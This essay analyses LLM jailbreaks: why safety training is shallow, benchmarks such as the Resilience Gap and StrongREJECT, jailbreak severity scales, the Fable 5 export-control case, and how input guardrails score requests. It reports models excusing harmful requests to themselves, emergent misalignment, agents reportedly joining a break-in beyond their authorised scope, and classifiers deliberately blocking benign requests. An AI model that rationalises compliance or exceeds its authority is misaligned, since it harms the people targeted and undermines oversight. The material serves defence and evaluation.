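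In the models that Qi and colleagues tested, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. They call this shallow safety alignment. In a further experiment, they used an unaligned version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, which had had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they supplied the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. Once an aligned model's answer had got past its opening without a refusal, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

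Ordinary training practice can explain this. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, because people don't naturally start explaining a crime and then decline. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback on its own answers, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

Training can make alignment less shallow. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn back to a refusal, which often made it more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged training method that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did, on average across three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless content become easier to tell apart in a model's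 internal state as an answer gets longer, though mainly at the special markers that normally open the model's turn. A model's internal state can therefore indicate that its answer is harmful even as the model continues writing it.

Millière's explanation is closer to competing objectives but more demanding. A normative conflict arises when norms require an agent to do two things and it cannot do both, as when helping a user would cause harm. He borrows the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between a *prima facie* duty, which counts in favour of an act but can give way to a stronger duty, and an all-things-considered judgement, which weighs every relevant duty in the situation. Someone who breaks a promise to prevent a serious accident has weighed two *prima facie* duties and reached such a judgement. According to Millière, safety training gives a model dispositions to help and to refuse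 but no reliable way to weigh them, so the wording of the prompt determines which prevails.

Millière argues that many successful pretexts are plausible, and that models can usually identify the absurd ones when asked about them directly. This is his reply to the objection that the model simply fails to notice a far-fetched cover story. People are vulnerable to the same kind of manipulation, for example by fraudsters who pose as colleagues with urgent problems. He argues that people resist it better because they can stop and deliberate, though tiredness and time pressure make this harder. His evidence on people comes from research on moral psychology and fraud rather than from giving people and models the same test, so it is uncertain how much better people do.

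A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may still lack this ability. Millière found that DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, could mention a safety concern in its reasoning and still give the harmful answer. He is more hopeful about deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about the text of its safety policy. With this training, OpenAI's o1 did better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting legitimate ones, but the strongest known jailbreak techniques still succeeded in 28% of attempts on one benchmark.

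Millière also argues that classifiers can easily spot attacks made of repeated or meaningless tokens, but that there is no universal way to detect attacks that exploit a conflict of norms. He is probably right about the pretext, which may be an ordinary sentence. But an input-side guardrail does not have to help the user, so in many cases it can ignore the pretext and check whether the input asks for working ransomware. It still faces Millière's problem when the provider allows a request for some purposes but not others, as with the hospital administrator.

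### The security view

All three accounts support part of the alignment argument, that the attacker found a weakness training had left in the model. A security engineer could accept this and still object to the conclusion, because almost any system fails under some attack, and an attacker is responsible for the attack even when the defenses are poor.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, sets out a version of this view. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match highly skilled people at most non-physical tasks, but its categories also fit current models. In misuse, the user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The paper also distinguishes mistakes,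 in which the system does not know its output will cause harm, and structural risks, in which harm arises from interactions among many parties, with no single one at fault.

They place jailbreaks under misuse. In their plan, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, make that training resistant to jailbreaks, and add monitoring and limits on access. Red teams, people authorised to attack the system to find its weaknesses, then test whether the protections are good enough. For misalignment, developers first improve supervision of what the model learns, then treat the finished model as an untrusted insider.

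This division works well for sorting problems by remedy, but it doesn't show that a jailbroken model was well aligned. Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap, and they use "knowingly" very broadly, even to include an instinctive bias the model has learned. If a model identifies a request as harmful in its reasoning and then complies, it arguably meets their definition of misalignment even though the user had bad intentions.

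Not every jailbreak is misuse either, since researchers write some of them and report them to the provider. A criminal could write the same jailbreak, so one can't tell from the writer's motive what was wrong with the model.

It seems best to give the two failures different names. From here on, "alignment failure" means restricted or unintended behaviour that arises from the model's own dispositions rather than from manipulation. A successful jailbreak is a failure to withstand manipulation. When it gets past safety training, it also shows that the model lacks worst-case alignment, so the argument at the start of this section is sound if "aligned" means aligned in the worst case. But a jailbreak does not show that the model would misbehave without being manipulated.

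### Does the plain request work too?

A tester can tell the two apart by also submitting the plain request as a control, as *Jailbroken* does. If the model answers the plain request for ransomware as well as the disguised one, the attacker didn't need a jailbreak.

The smaller test set in that study has 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. When Wei and colleagues submitted them unchanged, GPT-4 answered one (3%) and Claude v1.3 answered none. On both models, every request succeeded with at least one of the study's attacks. Nearly all the failures therefore depended on manipulation. The larger set of 317 requests can't support this conclusion because it contains only requests that both models refused, so its failure rate without an attack is zero however the models behave on other plain requests.

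The plain and disguised requests have to ask for the same thing, and testers should repeat both, since a model that picks tokens at random may refuse once and comply the next time. Complying is a failure only if the developer's policy restricts the behaviour. For example, a model that writes explicit fiction on request has not failed if the developer allows it.

### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons, the benchmarking consortium, turned this comparison into a measure. Goel and colleagues define it as follows:

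Resilience Gap = safe rate at baseline − safe rate under attack

The safe rate is the percentage of responses that do not violate the benchmark's safety standard. The baseline run uses plain prompts, and the attack run uses altered versions of the same prompts. If a model's safe rate falls from 95% in the baseline run to 80% in the attack run, its Resilience Gap is 15 percentage points. The gap does not include the 5% of responses that were already unsafe in the baseline run.

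The gap is a net figure because an attack can also turn an unsafe answer into a safe one, for example by confusing the model. The hypothetical counts below, for 1,000 prompts each attacked once, give the same 15-point gap.

| | Safe under attack | Unsafe under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe on the plain prompt | 780 | 170 | 950 |
| Unsafe on the plain prompt | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

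The attack caused 170 new failures and removed 20 old ones. Of the 200 unsafe answers under attack, 30 were to prompts that also got unsafe answers without it. Two models can have the same gap but quite different counts in the table. A small gap is also not always a good sign. A model that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of only 5 points because it was already failing so often.

In October 2025 Goel and colleagues reported results for 39 unnamed text models, all with published weights. They applied every attack technique to each of 1,200 prompts, which covered twelve categories of hazard. The table gives the overall result and the results for five of the categories.

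| Hazard | Safe at baseline (%) | Safe under attack (%) | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve categories | 79.89 | 60.07 | 19.81 |
| Sexual content | 59.28 | 52.87 | 6.41 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.92 | 58.67 | 15.25 |
| Non-violent crimes | 82.26 | 59.99 | 22.27 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.90 | 56.38 | 23.51 |
| Hate | 88.90 | 63.19 | 25.71 |

Models already gave unsafe answers to about 20% of plain prompts, and the attacks roughly doubled that rate. MLCommons states on its project page that no model's jailbreak score equalled its safety rating. This is true of the scores, but on the benchmark's five-grade scale, from Poor to Excellent, four models kept the same grade under attack, 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two. A smaller test of five models that accept images used only two attack techniques and found a gap of 25.27 points, although one model did slightly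 better under attack.

These numbers are not a survey of the industry, because Goel and colleagues took the models that were easiest to run from a list of the 100 leading open models and skipped any that failed to work in their setup. They also gave every technique equal weight, although two had a large effect and one had almost none. Adding more weak techniques would shrink the gap without making any model safer.

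The judging is a more serious problem. A language model judged whether each response was violating, and the researchers checked it against 921 labelled items altered with the attack techniques. The judge passed 17.1% of the violating responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the acceptable ones. If it had flagged that many acceptable responses in the baseline run, a perfectly safe model would have scored only 70.3%. The average baseline score was 79.89%, so the judge must have made fewer of these errors on plain prompts. Some of the Resilience Gap may come from the judge wrongly flagging more of the responses to attacks, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

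Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is less accurate than they would accept in a full release. In February 2026 MLCommons published a method for classifying attacks, but no new scores. It recommended checking the judge separately for each family of attack, because an overall figure can hide poor performance on some of them.

Even with a perfect judge, the gap would be more useful for measuring how much worse a system gets under known attacks than for explaining why. A baseline failure may be an alignment failure, or the developer's policy may be looser than the benchmark's. That could explain part of the low baseline for sexual content, which some developers allow. A safe response under attack may mean that the model refused or that it misunderstood. For a complete service, the gap would also not show whether a failure got past the model's training, a guardrail or both.

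### Hard cases

In some incidents, the model does something it should not even though nobody used a jailbreak. The provider then needs to know whether the input contained anything a check could have detected.

Sometimes a model answers a plainly harmful request, such as one for ransomware. Shah and colleagues would call this misuse, because the user wanted to cause harm. But nobody manipulated the model, so it is also an alignment failure if the developer meant the model to refuse. These failures, which make up the 5 points of baseline failure in the example above, are the ones an input check could most readily prevent, because the request states exactly what the user wants. The check wouldn't need to recognize jailbreak techniques.

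Suppose someone in distress talks to a chatbot every evening. At first it responds to talk of self-harm as its developer intended, but after hundreds of messages it begins to agree with the person and eventually gives information that its policy restricts. The person was not trying to bypass the chatbot's safeguards, so this is an alignment failure, even though the transcript may resemble a multi-turn attack. Mismatched generalisation would explain the failure if the safety training contained few conversations of that length.

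A check on only the latest message might find nothing, because "so what should I do tonight?" looks harmless without the history. A check that read the whole conversation could detect the risk to the person. There was no manipulation, so a guardrail trained only to recognise jailbreaks would miss that risk. The safety benchmark that Goel and colleagues built theirs on uses single-turn exchanges, so a good score on it doesn't show that a guardrail would catch this case.

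Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested open models on 313 plainly harmful requests before and after extra training in mathematics, coding or other reasoning tasks. The rate of harmful answers rose from less than 5% before the training to between 60% and 95% afterwards. In 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, the written reasoning contained a step that excused the request, such as an assumption that the user was a security professional or was writing fiction, though the user had said nothing to suggest it.

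Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, but the requests were plain, so it is not a jailbreak in the sense used here. It is an alignment failure that developers caused by accident with harmless training data. The models could still recognise harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. Measurements inside one model suggested that the excuses lowered its internal estimate of harm and made it more inclined to comply. When the researchers raised that estimate, the model refused again. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data produced a model that refused more than 95% of harmful requests on safety benchmarks.

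The harmful-answer rates may sound more alarming than they should, since Yong and Bach set a low bar for harm, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their results are also encouraging for input checks. When asked only to label each request as safe or unsafe, the same models were right 95% to 99% of the time. All the requests were harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%, and the test did not measure false positives. Still, a separate check may recognise a harmful request that a model fails to refuse.

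In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of these models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. For comparison, the researchers trained other models, which they called "jailbroken", to comply with harmful requests. These complied with harmful requests more often than the insecure-code models did, but were much less likely to give harmful answers to harmless questions.

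Neither change was a jailbreak, since both came from training, but comparing them shows that a weakened tendency to refuse is a different fault from a tendency to volunteer harmful content. An input check would not have helped with the insecure-code models, because a question such as what to do when bored contains nothing to detect. The provider would have to check the answers or find the problem before releasing the model.

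**Agents that exceed their authority.** An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, to complete a task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation the month before. When an agent exceeds its authorised scope without being led there by an attacker's prompt, the fault is an alignment failure, even if the result looks like a crime. An input check might notice that the task involves hacking, but a provider that has authorised the task would let it through. Evidence that the agent has exceeded its scope appears later, in the commands it runs and the systems it contacts.

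## When a jailbreak has succeeded, and how serious it is

A tester has to judge whether a jailbreak obtained the restricted behaviour, and then how much that adds to what attackers can already do. Suppose the disguised request for ransomware gets past every safeguard and the model replies with a program. If the program encrypts files, the attack has clearly worked. If it crashes immediately, the model has still failed to refuse, but the attacker has nothing to use yet. Even a working program may make little difference if the attacker could easily have got the same code from another model.

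### Why a missing refusal is a poor test

The quickest way to score an attack is to search the reply for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count the attack as a success if none appear. This method misses successes when a model apologises but writes the requested malware anyway. It also counts failures as successes when the model sounds willing but gives a vague, wrong or irrelevant answer.

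In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues argued that researchers had often exaggerated how well their attacks worked, with some claiming success rates near 100%. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, scores a refusal as zero and any other answer by how specific and convincing it is. Earlier scoring methods rated the attacks much more highly than StrongREJECT or human judges did. This was partly because attacks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable.

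A jailbroken model's answer can be convincing but wrong, and few graders can check whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, jailbroke the models, and marked their answers. Every attack they tried got the models to answer mathematics questions again, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. They call this loss the jailbreak tax. If a model normally solves 80 problems out of 100 but solves only 20 after a jailbreak, the tax is 60/80, or 75%.

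The jailbreak tax, the loss of answer quality that a jailbreak can cause, varies from one attack to another. An attacker who can tell a good answer from a bad one can sometimes avoid the loss by trying again. Someone who asks for ransomware can run the program on a spare computer and ask the model to correct it, while a novice with a faulty recipe for a chemical may have no safe way to find the fault. The tax therefore probably gives less protection in cybersecurity than in chemistry.

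An attack success rate can differ severalfold depending on what counts as success. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts to get malware. The model refuses 60 times, gives an off-topic answer 15 times and gives an on-topic answer 25 times, and 10 of the on-topic answers contain code that runs. The attack success rate is 40% if anything but a refusal counts, 25% if the answer has to be on topic and 10% if the code has to run.

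0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, checks answers for particular content. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* has five standard tests, four on drugs and weapons and one on reproducing the opening chapter of a Harry Potter novel. A submission must score at least 70% on a drugs or weapons test, or 80% on the novel. 0DIN tries not to give credit for empty answers. In one test, for instance, a model gets no credit for naming a relevant substance while warning about its dangers. An answer can still contain the right items but combine them wrongly, so only the copyright test, which compares the answer with a known text, measures exactly what it is meant to.

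The on-topic test best fits the working definition used here. Anthropic's list of prohibited uses for Fable 5 includes developing, improving and debugging malware, so a model that writes malware has violated the policy even if the program doesn't work. How useful the program is affects the severity. Separating success from severity also helps when testing an input-side guardrail. If the guardrail passes the disguised request and the model writes something useless, the attacker has gained little, but the guardrail has still missed a jailbreak that a better model might answer well.

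### The safety margin, and what a jailbreak unblocks

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use covers penetration testing and the writing of exploits, code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Security professionals do this work every day and design it to closely resemble an attack. It differs from a real attack in who does it and with whose permission, which the text of a request rarely proves. Low-risk dual use leans towards defence and includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Benign uses include debugging, fixing known flaws and incident response of the kind the hospital administrator needs.

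Anthropic intends its classifiers to block prohibited and high-risk requests and allow benign ones. It expects many low-risk requests to get through but deliberately blocks a large fraction of them. These blocks make up most of the safety margin, which also includes blocks on some plainly benign requests. A request has to look very clearly safe to avoid being blocked, and a user blocked within this margin sees what looks like a model refusing a reasonable request.

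The margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can do. A technique that makes requests look only slightly safer to the classifier will first unblock those closest to the boundary, which are mostly harmless when the margin is wide. The margin would help much less against a technique that stopped the classifier from recognising cybersecurity requests at all.

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks something inside the safety margin, or sometimes something ambiguous, but none of the core harmful behaviours. A hospital administrator who rewords a blocked question until the model answers it has arguably carried out a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, and Anthropic considers this the most worrying kind.

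Anthropic typically rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do. This is reasonable as a general rule, but an attacker who wants only ransomware doesn't need a broader jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak for ransomware could matter more to a hospital than a broad one that produces poor answers on every subject.

Counting universal jailbreaks also requires a numerical threshold for "universal". FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI security, counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cybersecurity (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). By this rule, an attack that works on 76% of cybersecurity requests and nothing else is universal, but one that works on 70% of requests in each of five domains is not. When Anthropic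 described its categories at the end of June 2026, it said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it thought making any model fully immune to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The US government then learned of a report in which Amazon researchers described a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June it placed both models under export controls, citing national security. The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

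Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the talks had made "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on general release the next day.

Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. It reports that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models it names could produce the demonstration code, even Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive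 work and had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos 5.

If Anthropic is right, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from the technique. But the company had a strong interest in concluding this, because the government had taken its newest products off the market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that developers grade how serious the jailbreaks of their own models are and have reason to understate it, since a serious jailbreak damages their reputation for safety. Gleave runs FAR.AI and so has a professional interest in outside testing, but developers do have this incentive.

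Anthropic doesn't say whether the weaker models in its comparison searched the code from scratch or had help finding the right part, and it is much easier to confirm a flaw when you know where to look. The examples in Amazon's report also don't establish the limit of what the technique could do. To find that limit, a tester would have to try it on vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 can find. Anthropic may have done this, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the report. Anyone with the report could repeat the comparison, since outsiders can use most of the models on Anthropic's list.

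The exploit demonstration is harder to dismiss than the vulnerabilities. In its later list of categories, Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk dual use and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A demonstration of one flaw is not a finished attack tool, and what Anthropic considers a minor jailbreak can include ambiguous behaviour, but by Anthropic's list the demonstration still seems to go beyond the safety margin.

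Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". Under the working definition it was a successful jailbreak, however little an attacker could have done with it, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked the behaviour and the researchers got past the block. A sceptic could say that getting a model to do routine defensive work, which other models do anyway, doesn't deserve the name, but that objection is about severity. Anyone who reserves the word for harmful cases has to settle how dangerous a finding is before naming it, and in this case the parties disagreed about the danger.

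Anthropic worked with the government on a retrained classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it does not measure how well the classifier would block a different technique with the same aim.

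When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user may still learn the same thing. This arrangement makes sense if the aim is to stop the technique from being used for something only Fable 5 can do, but it would be odd if the vulnerabilities in the report were dangerous in themselves.

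Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless coding and debugging requests the retrained classifier flags, so outsiders cannot tell how much the fix disrupts legitimate work. CyberScoop expected the fix to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive cybersecurity. It also quoted Christopher Padilla, an export control official under George W. Bush, who welcomed the lifting of the controls but said the administration's record on AI showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* raised the question of how anyone would assess the next jailbreak.

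### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic had complained that governments had no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak called for action. After Fable 5 returned, it published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it had been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of a domain expert, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
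- **Breadth** is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero.

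Capability gain concerns expertise in cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A technique might need an expert in prompting but give that person the abilities of an expert hacker, or the reverse. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the answers. If a jailbroken model lists fifty possible vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker needs expertise to identify them, which lowers the score. The scale therefore accounts for something close to the jailbreak tax.

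An assessor scores capability gain first. If the score is zero, the assessment ends and the finding is CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, up to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think it underestimates the risk, but they can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique had exposed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, if no fix was likely soon, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous in combination with others. A rule like this is needed because the scores are added together, so a technique that scores zero for breadth and discoverability can have a low total even when the one thing it produces is alarming.

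Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. In two of its hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model that month and it finds the flaw when no other tool can. In the third, someone uses a jailbreak to find the flaw today, when it is well known and every scanner detects it. The model does essentially the same thing in all three cases, but Anthropic rates the third CJS-0 because the capability gain is zero, and rates the first two as more severe.

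This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, because an attacker with a free scanner doesn't need a jailbreak. But if one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities in any other company's model drops to a lower level, even though attackers are now better equipped. Because the scale measures what one more jailbreak adds, scores can stay low while the overall danger grows.

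### Two other ways to score a jailbreak

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework also covers successful jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, and scores each one from 0 to 3 on four components. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists them as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which correspond closely to Anthropic's axes. The Forum invited public comments until 21 December.

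Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens the framework to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws. He reports that capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rating, and is measured against a baseline that moves as other tools improve. A technique that is easy and public but adds little therefore can't rate highly on those features alone. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues more generally that organisations need a standard way to compare jailbreaks and decide which to deal with first, because nobody will ever fully eliminate them.

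0DIN's JEF also takes CVSS as its model but scores different things. Its formula gives a number from 0 to 10:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.3 × *RT* + 0.3 × *FD*)

*BV* is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique affects, and *BM* is the share of tested models. *RT*, for retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which it works, set to zero if it can't move from one subject to another. *FD*, for fidelity, is the average quality of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's worked example, a technique affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces answers of 80% quality. With each of the four terms multiplied by 10, the score is:

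1.5 + 1.05 + 2 + 2.4 = 6.95

0DIN gives the vendor term more weight than the model term because it considers getting past several companies' defences more serious than getting past several models from one company. It also requires a technique to work on at least one model from a company other than xAI, Mistral or Cohere, whose models it found broke content policies too easily. This requirement is a little like the plain-request control, since success against a model that rarely refuses is little evidence that the technique works.

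| | Anthropic's CJS | The Forum's framework | 0DIN's JEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Several kinds of restricted content |
| Result | A level from 0 to 4 | A rating from four scores of 0 to 3 | A number from 0 to 10 |
| Compares the output with what other tools can do | Yes | Yes | No |
| Considers how easy the technique is to use and to find | Yes | Yes | No |
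| Counts the vendors and models affected | No | No | Yes |
| Scores the quality of answers | As part of capability gain | Not as a separate component | Yes |

JEF's largest omission is that it doesn't compare a jailbreak's output with what existing tools already provide. A jailbreak that perfectly copies something from the first page of search results gets full marks for fidelity. The formula also leaves out how much skill the technique takes and whether it is already public. The CJS scale and the Forum's framework cover these points, but neither includes how many companies' models the technique works on. A government would presumably want to know that before restricting only one company's models.

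None of the three has a separate score for what the jailbroken system is connected to. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident depends on its consequences, such as whether it led to unauthorised access or set off automated actions. The same technique might get an embarrassing paragraph out of a public chatbot but cause a data breach when used on an agent with access to customer records. A developer rating a technique can't know about every application built on its model, so a company that runs such an agent would also have to make its own assessment.

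### How each would rate the Fable 5 finding

The ratings that follow are inferences from the published rules, since they all depend on disputed or missing facts about Amazon's report.

On the CJS scale, the rating depends almost entirely on capability gain. If weaker models could do everything that the technique obtained from Fable 5, the gain is zero and the finding is rated CJS-0. If the technique would also have worked on vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find, the gain is above zero and the other axes also affect the rating. Breadth would then matter, because the technique exposed several vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's account is correct, the Forum's framework would probably also give a low rating, because capability gain limits how high the rating can go.

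JEF would score the finding quite differently. Its standard tests don't cover cybersecurity, but its formula can still be applied. 0DIN caps its counts at five vendors and 31 models. If the technique works only on Fable 5, can't be transferred to other subjects, and produces perfect answers, it scores about 3.5, and answer quality accounts for 3 of those points.

If an assessor also counts as affected the eight other models that Anthropic says could produce the exploit demonstration, the total becomes nine models from three vendors and the score rises to about 4.9. Anthropic's main evidence that the finding was harmless would then make it look more serious under JEF. An assessor should count those models only if they had refused the plain request and the technique got past the refusal. The score can therefore depend heavily on whether other models produce the same output because the technique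 defeats their safeguards or because there was little to protect.

The outcome of the dispute would have depended on who chose the scale and who applied it. Anthropic published its draft after the controls were lifted, and the rule that an assessment ends if capability gain is zero would have settled the dispute in Anthropic's favour. The Log4Shell example is a good reason for the rule, independent of the dispute. But the ban on lowering a calculated level offers less protection than it seems to, because a developer that wants a low rating can score capability gain as zero at the start.

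Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to help extend it to other catastrophic risks, but they don't think developers should make the final judgement on their own models. They propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would publish how many times it did so. In the longer term, they want a separate organisation to receive and grade reports. In a case like Fable 5, that organisation could run Amazon's technique on vulnerabilities that weaker models miss, and measure the capability gain without relying on Anthropic's comparison.

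## How an input-side guardrail decides

An input-side guardrail computes a score for each input, compares it with a threshold and takes an action, such as blocking the request. Guardrails differ mainly in how they compute the score. The simplest look for forbidden words, while some of the newest have a language model write out a case for and against the input before giving a verdict.

### What the guardrail reads

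The operator first decides how much of the input to send to the guardrail. Checking only the latest message takes the least compute and is enough for the plain request for ransomware, but not for multi-turn attacks. Checking the whole conversation can cover those, but the guardrail then rereads the old messages every time a new one arrives. In a conversation of 20 messages with 200 tokens each, a guardrail that reads only the latest message processes 4,000 tokens in total, and one that rereads everything processes 42,000.

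The guardrail may also need to screen text from third parties. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a check on emails that Google's model Gemini had retrieved. The guardrail should receive such a passage together with its source, as with the hidden text in a CV.

A text classifier can score a PDF or spreadsheet only after software extracts its text. Software can also extract any written words from an image, but this leaves out what the picture shows, so some guardrails accept images directly. If the main model can read a format that the guardrail can't, that part of the input goes unchecked unless the service converts or rejects it.

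### From a score to an action

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, give the basic decision as a formula. For an input *P*, the guardrail computes a score *s*(*P*) and blocks the input if

*s*(*P*) > τ

where τ is the threshold. The table shows invented scores for five inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and what happens to each at two thresholds.

| Input | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
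|---|---|---|---|
| The plain request for ransomware | 0.97 | Blocked | Blocked |
| The hospital administrator's question | 0.71 | Blocked (false positive) | Allowed |
| The disguised request for ransomware | 0.58 | Blocked | Allowed (false negative) |
| A student's question about how a famous piece of malware spread | 0.35 | Allowed | Allowed |
| A bank customer's question about a mortgage | 0.02 | Allowed | Allowed |

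Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches the disguised request but also blocks the administrator's question. A threshold of 0.65 would block the question and let the request through. No threshold gets both right, because the question scores higher than the request, so fixing the problem requires a better way of scoring.

Researchers can measure the quality of the scores separately from the threshold. A common measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate input. The table has two restricted requests and three legitimate ones, which makes six pairs. The restricted request scores higher in five of the six, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect scores would give 1.

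To set a threshold, an operator can score a large sample of legitimate inputs and decide what share of them it is willing to block. For a false positive rate of 1%, the operator picks the score that 1% of the sample exceeds. Anthropic's safety margin amounts to deliberately choosing a low threshold. The chosen rate holds only for traffic like the sample, so a threshold tuned on general conversation could block far more than 1% of security teams' questions.

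A service can also use two thresholds and more than two actions. It might allow anything below 0.4, block anything above 0.9, and send anything in between to a slower, more accurate check. The administrator's question, which scored 0.71, and the disguised request would both go to the slower check. If that check also includes the earlier messages, in which the administrator described the attack on the hospital, it may be able to distinguish the two.

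The service can also pass a suspicious input to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, or answer it normally and log it for review. A false positive does less harm when the action is milder, so the operator can set a lower threshold for a mild action such as logging than for blocking.

### Word rules and statistical tests

A word rule blocks any input that contains a listed word or matches a listed pattern. Word rules are fast, and anyone can see why one blocked an input. A rule against "ransomware" would stop the plain request, but it would also stop the administrator and miss a disguised request that avoids the word. Word rules also ignore context, so a rule against "killing" would block programmers, who routinely talk of "killing" a process when they mean stopping a program.

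Statistical tests measure how unusual a text is, whatever its subject. They are meant for optimisation attacks, whose automated search often produces gibberish that a language model predicts badly. Perplexity measures how badly:

PPL = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) )

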